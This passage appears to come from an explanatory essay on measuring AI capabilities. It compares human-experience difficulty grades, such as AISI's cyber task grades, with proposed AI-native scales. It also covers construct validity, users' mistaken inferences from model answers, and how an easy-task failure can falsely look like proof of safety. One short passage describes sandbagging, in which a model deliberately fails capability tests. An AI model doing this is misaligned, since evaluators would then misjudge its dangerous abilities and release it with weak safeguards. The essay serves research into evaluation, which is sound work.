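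The topics and top level of these scales are based on human abilities, but experts order the levels by difficulty for AI. That order could change even if human abilities don't. If a new model could do the tasks at level 4 but not those at level 3, the scale would have no good rating for it. The OECD also rates the state of the art as a whole, and notes that any single system may lack some of the abilities at the level assigned to the state of the art. This may be good enough for a labour ministry, but a company can't use it to predict what its own model will fail at.

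The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 short tasks in four grades.

| Grade | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
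| Apprentice | about 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | over 10 years | 8 |

A minister can understand "a task that takes a professional ten years to learn" much faster than "an ability of 4.3". But grades based on experience are less exact than they look, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes apprentice tasks as needing less than one year of experience, rather than one to three.

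Eight expert tasks is also a very small sample. If a model failed all eight in one attempt each, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 31%, because a model with that rate would fail all eight about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

### Tests designed for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop reading AI scores on human tests as evidence of human traits. They compare the practice to clipping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and score a test's questions according to how a particular group of people answers them, so the same scoring may not work for a language model.

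In a simple version of their argument, an answer to question i depends on a hidden trait ξ:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose that for people α is 2 and λ is 3. Ignoring noise, an answer scored 8 implies a trait level of 2. If λ were 1 for language models and α were still 2, the same answer would imply a level of 6. If λ were 0, the trait could not be inferred from the answer.

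A test has measurement invariance if people and models with the same trait level have the same chances of giving each answer. Differential item functioning, as on the chemistry test, means that individual items lack this property.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find the traits on which models differ. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may mean nothing for a model, and some useful AI traits may have no human counterpart. They also note that AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can change one detail of a question and give it to exactly the same model again.

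*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) warned against reusing human intelligence tests, because developers who know the tasks can work out the solutions themselves and program them into the system. It recommended borrowing psychologists' methods instead and testing how well a system acquires new skills.

### Scales for any kind of mind

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the ADeLe method, wrote the 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. He, Zhou and their colleagues argue that explanations of AI behaviour need to refer to abilities that are "meaningful for humans" but also apply to machines. Words such as "reasoning" lasted because they help people explain and predict what others do, and the team thinks some of these words can also help explain and predict what AI does.

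Their list of abilities draws on research into animal minds and AI as well as human psychology. They kept only the abilities that apply to language models and so dropped sound processing. An earlier rubric for the same list had been used to code the abilities needed for workers' jobs and for AI benchmarks, so general scales could in principle support comparisons like the OECD's.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that a model's ability score shouldn't depend on which other models researchers test, and ADeLe achieves this. But ADeLe's levels depend on unchecked assumptions about how many people could succeed. Results from 15 language models don't establish that a level measures the same thing in a person, so Sühr and colleagues' objection applies here too.

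### Does a human test lose its validity on a model?

Whether capability evaluations should use difficulty scales built for AI depends on what someone concludes from the score. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the ability the test is named after.

A test can produce high scores without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. One of its sentences says that a tree crashed through a roof and that "it" has to be repaired, and the model must decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A model can get this right simply because people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a language model nonsensical versions of such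 sentences. It still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, though random guessing would give 50% at most.

Sühr and colleagues' argument is well supported when the conclusion is about a trait. Personality questionnaires word some of their statements in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can score near the human average and appear to have a normal personality only because of how the test is scored.

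Their argument has less force for tasks with a checkable result. If a model breaks into a test computer, it has shown that it can, whether or not it has anything like a security expert's knowledge. Human results can also predict a model's results without measurement invariance. The number of people who solved a Dutch word puzzle predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's successes fairly well, but students' results on the chemistry test were almost no help in predicting chatbots' results. When a test's structure doesn't carry over to models, its predictions need to be checked again, though some will hold.

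Jung and colleagues (2026), whom Sühr and colleagues cite, ran that kind of check on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. They compared models' rankings on the questionnaires with their rankings on related practical tasks, and concluded that the questionnaires don't transfer to language models. This is stronger evidence against a human test than a difference in structure, because the score is meant to predict how models behave on such tasks.

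Sühr and colleagues do not object to using benchmarks to rank models. When other researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, accuracies changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

### What people infer from a model's answers

Even an accurate grade can mislead if people read too much into it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

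For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. A predictor trained on the judgements put the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that seeing a model pass an easy question about colour would barely affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, while seeing it fail would be more likely to change their minds. Someone who assumed that the same things are hard for models and people would reason this way.

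This assumption can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who understands model A's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets every answer right. The same user sees model B solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with all three subjects, gives it equal numbers of problems from each, and gets a third of the answers wrong.

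Vafa and colleagues conclude that this happens in practice when mistakes are costly, but their evidence is thin. They compared the predictor's simulated beliefs with the results of eight models, rather than watching people use the models. In the strictest setting, where a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, the score depends almost entirely on how much the simulated users doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. This means that simulated users gave GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's roughly 61%.

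Other early experiments support the basic idea more directly. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people predicted ChatGPT's results on maths tasks where its success was uncorrelated with the tasks' difficulty for humans. They still relied heavily on human difficulty, and seeing many more results didn't fully correct their predictions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

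*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players see 28 tasks, including a crossword and a tic-tac-toe position, and estimate the probability that GPT-4 will solve each one. The penalty for each answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the player gave to the actual outcome. Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per task, and being 99% sure of the wrong outcome gives a penalty of 4.6.

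On a results page from the game, the other players' average penalty was about 1.40 overall, and on 26 of the 28 tasks it was worse than 0.69, the penalty for never moving the slider. A few very confident mistakes can raise an average a lot, though, so most players may still have done better than that. If nine players give the right outcome 60% and one gives it 1%, the average penalty is 0.92, even though nine of the ten did better than 0.69. Carlini was also interested in questions that reveal surprising strengths and weaknesses, so the tasks were probably harder to forecast than ordinary ones. The game shows that people were overconfident about GPT-4, but it doesn't show that human difficulty misled them.

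This evidence is old. The experiments are from 2023 and 2024, and Carlini warns on his page that its questions are about GPT-4 at launch. People have since had years of practice with chatbots.

A newer experiment suggests that users may not mind odd patterns of failure as much as researchers expected. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

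The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gap of about three cents, as large as the effect of two extra errors.

Anthis and colleagues point out that both patterns were easy to notice because the errors always fell at one end of the scale. Real failures rarely follow such a clear pattern. The comparison also uses average bids, so it can't show whether people who saw errors on easy diagrams lowered their bids most on the hard ones, which is the inference that matters most for safety.

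### When an easy failure looks like proof of safety

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could break into a hospital's network unaided. A full test is slow and expensive, so the evaluators begin with a task a trainee could do in ten minutes. The model fails, and they conclude that it is far from capable of an attack that would take an expert days. The company then releases the model with weak safeguards.

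How much the failure should reassure them depends on how often a dangerous model would also fail the easy task. Say the evaluators start with a 20% suspicion that the model can carry out the attack, and that harmless models fail the easy task 60% of the time. If dangerous models were like human experts and failed it only 1% of the time, the suspicion should drop to

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.4%.

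If dangerous models failed it 30% of the time, the suspicion should drop only to 11%, which is about 27 times as high.

The example is invented, but AISI's results are a reason to take it seriously. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models completed apprentice-level tasks only half the time on average. Yet a model tested that year had completed at least one expert-level task, so failures on apprentice-level tasks did not rule out success on expert-level ones.

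A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but it had not detected one doing so unprompted in its tests.

Evaluations can also overestimate what a model can do. AISI reports that models beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments but still had trouble designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Expert-level answers were therefore a poor guide to whether a model could complete the whole job.

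Evaluators can avoid having to rank tasks by difficulty if they test models on something close to the dangerous task itself. AISI does this with simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI records how far a model gets, but cautions that this doesn't show whether the model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The networks also have no active defenders, so success on one doesn't show that a real attack would work.

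### Which scales last, and which inform decisions?

Tests built for AI have usually not lasted long. *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles, which the best models now solve almost perfectly, and the third version of the puzzles lasted only about six months. Predictions based on how models work, such as spelling errors caused by tokenization, have also become less reliable.

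Human grades have this problem too. A grade such as "ten years' experience" will mean the same in 2030, but it stops being useful once models pass every task in it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newest models are beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber tests.

A difficulty scale can measure the same thing for every model, but the level at which models fail is likely to change on any scale. For example, the number of dependent steps in a puzzle is the same for every model, but the number at which models start to fail keeps rising. Researchers can account for this by estimating a new failure curve for each model, as METR does using the time tasks take humans. This doesn't work if the scale is built from older models' failures, because the order of the tasks by difficulty may change for newer models.

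Sühr and colleagues admit that rapid progress in AI is an unsolved problem for their proposal. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a stable population, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, or whether next year's models would belong to the same population.

A scale without human anchors can still inform decisions about risk. In 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it matched a model from the previous November. AISI concludes that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

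Defenders can use that estimate, which only compares models with each other, to judge roughly how long they have before anyone can download today's capabilities. But it is useful only if they already know what the older closed models can do to a real network. To make a decision, they need to link the comparison to consequences, and a human grade is just one way to do that.

An experiment can measure the consequences more directly, and readers can see why its result matters without a difficulty rating for the task. AISI had people without a scientific background write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, using either an AI model or just the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

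### What an AI-native construct must show

A difficulty scale built for AI would define difficulty by how AI systems work or fail, without reference to human performance. Its designers would have to settle on the definition before seeing the results, because difficulty estimates calculated from models' failures are circular.

Agreement with existing benchmarks isn't enough to validate a scale either. Sühr and colleagues imagine a test called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks do well on it. All of those scores might reflect only how much computing power went into training. A better definition would be something like "the number of dependent steps a model must carry out itself", with written rules for counting them and a prediction that could fail. Hernández-Orallo mentions a protocol called PREP-Eval for registering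 AI evaluations in advance, which could help enforce these requirements.

The construct must then predict failures on new items, including items from benchmarks that its designers didn't use. GPT-4o's single rating of overall difficulty would be a demanding baseline, because it predicted reasoning models' performance on new benchmarks nearly as well as ADeLe's 18 scales did. A new construct is worth measuring only if it predicts failures better than that rating.

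It should also measure the same thing in different models, which many benchmarks probably don't. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a developer trains a model on legal texts, and it gains 20 percentage points in law but loses 50 in chemistry, it will answer about 200 more questions correctly. Its average goes up, but few people would say it has become more intelligent. To check whether the construct measures the same thing in different models, researchers could set its scoring rules using one group of models, then apply them unchanged to a later generation from other companies.

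Finally, people must be able to use an AI-native scale. A long list of attention weights might predict failure well and still be useless to a hospital or a regulator. Researchers could measure usability by giving one group of users AISI-style grades for a set of tasks and another group the AI-native scores, then having both forecast a model's results under Carlini's scoring rule. If the second group's forecasts were no better, the new scale would have little to offer them, even if software could use it to predict failures accurately.
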